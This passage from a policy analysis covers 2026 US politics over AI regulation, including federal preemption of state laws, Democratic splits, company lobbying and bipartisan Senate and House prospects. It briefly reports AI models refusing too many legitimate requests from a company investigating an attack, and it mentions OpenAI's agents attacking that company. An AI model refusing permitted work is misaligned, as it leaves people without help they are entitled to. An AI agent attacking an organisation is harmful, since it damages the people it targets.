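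In June, the White House also offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of people and age checks in return for preemption, a block on state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). Free speech groups objected. A deal that included safety tests might get Trump's signature, but it would give Democrats who defend state laws a reason to vote no.

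### Divisions among Democrats

Lori Trahan ran into that problem in June, when she and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. A commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected it the same day, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO (the main federation of American trade unions), the ACLU (a civil liberties group) and Americans for Responsible Innovation also opposed the preemption.

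Trahan defended the draft as a way to address the threats "without smothering American innovation". Lieu agreed that regulation was urgent but said its supporters first had to build a consensus. He promised that his commission would give Hakeem Jeffries its own plan by the end of the year. The sponsors later narrowed the preemption clause, which may have won over some critics, but the June dispute shows that a Republican partner does not guarantee Democratic votes.

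Other Democrats and their allies want to go well beyond testing. In his published letter, Senator Hickenlooper asked the party's leaders to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Bernie Sanders wants the government to take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies, with seats on their boards. Roll Call reported that Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, so interest in the idea crosses party lines.

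Some on the left doubt that a new safety law is necessary. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argued that panic leads to bad policy and that the government could use existing laws. They suspected that AI companies might want to slow down because of their finances rather than fear of catastrophe. Existing law can punish an attacker and perhaps a negligent company, but it gives no federal agency a clear duty to repeat the GAO's tests.

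Even the senators who signed Gillibrand's letter worried about driving customers to Chinese models. They wrote that the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models refused too many of its requests. A badly written rule against dangerous answers could force companies to do this more often.

### The companies and their lobby

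By September, some of the industry's most prominent leaders were calling for more government oversight than Trump wanted, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). Companies may find it easier to support oversight in general than a particular test, and it is unclear whether any of the four companies in the GAO's audit would support mandatory covert testing of its platform.

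Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have previously taken different positions on regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law before it passed. Wimbish and Dayen wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down and for the largest companies to be free to coordinate. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Google asked the administration in 2025 to replace state rules on frontier models with national ones.

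SpaceXAI's record is less clear. Its lawsuit against Colorado shows that it will fight a state AI law, but that law has little to do with attack planning. In 2024 its founder, Elon Musk, supported a California bill that would have required safety audits of the most advanced models.

Wimbish and Dayen also cited signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up their own standards body. Such a body could share methods for blocking jailbreaks, which would help address the GAO's findings, but it would also let the companies choose the standard they have to meet. Together with the September accord, these signs suggest the dispute is now more about who picks the examiners and who can act on a bad result than about whether outsiders should examine models.

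Much of the industry's lobbying concerns preemption. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigns for one national framework. Companies may also become more careful about what they promise voluntarily. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises them to think hard before making commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and the states.

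### Where the parties already agree

Six Republicans who will sit in the new Senate have worked with Democrats on AI safety or security. Josh Hawley has bills on testing and liability, Jim Banks has a research bill with Hassan, and Jerry Moran sponsored her 2024 bill on extreme risks. Cruz and John Thune were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar in September, and Mike Rounds joined Maria Cantwell's letter to the White House. A bill that all six supported could pass the Senate with two votes to spare but would be five votes short of overriding a veto.

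No bill has the support of all six, and Cruz, who prefers light regulation, may not vote for Hawley's mandatory tests. Thune's involvement may matter most because, as the Republican leader, he can make it easier for others to vote yes.

In the House, Obernolte and two other Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act, Celeste Maloy sponsors the SAFE AI Act, and Nathaniel Moran sponsors the "kill switch" bill with Lieu. These Republican sponsors are far fewer than the 28 to 30 Republicans needed to override a veto, though bills usually attract more votes than sponsors. House Republican leaders endorsed the White House's March proposal and said they would work with Democrats on it, according to Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality*. Steve Scalise, the second-ranking House Republican, supports preemption but wanted AI legislation to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee rather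 than from Obernolte.

Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that the threat of a veto should push Congress toward light rules that address the main concerns. Londono is probably right about what can pass soon. August Pfluger's yearly assessment of terrorists' use of AI and Banks's research competitions create no new regulator and require nothing of AI companies, so Trump has little reason to veto them.
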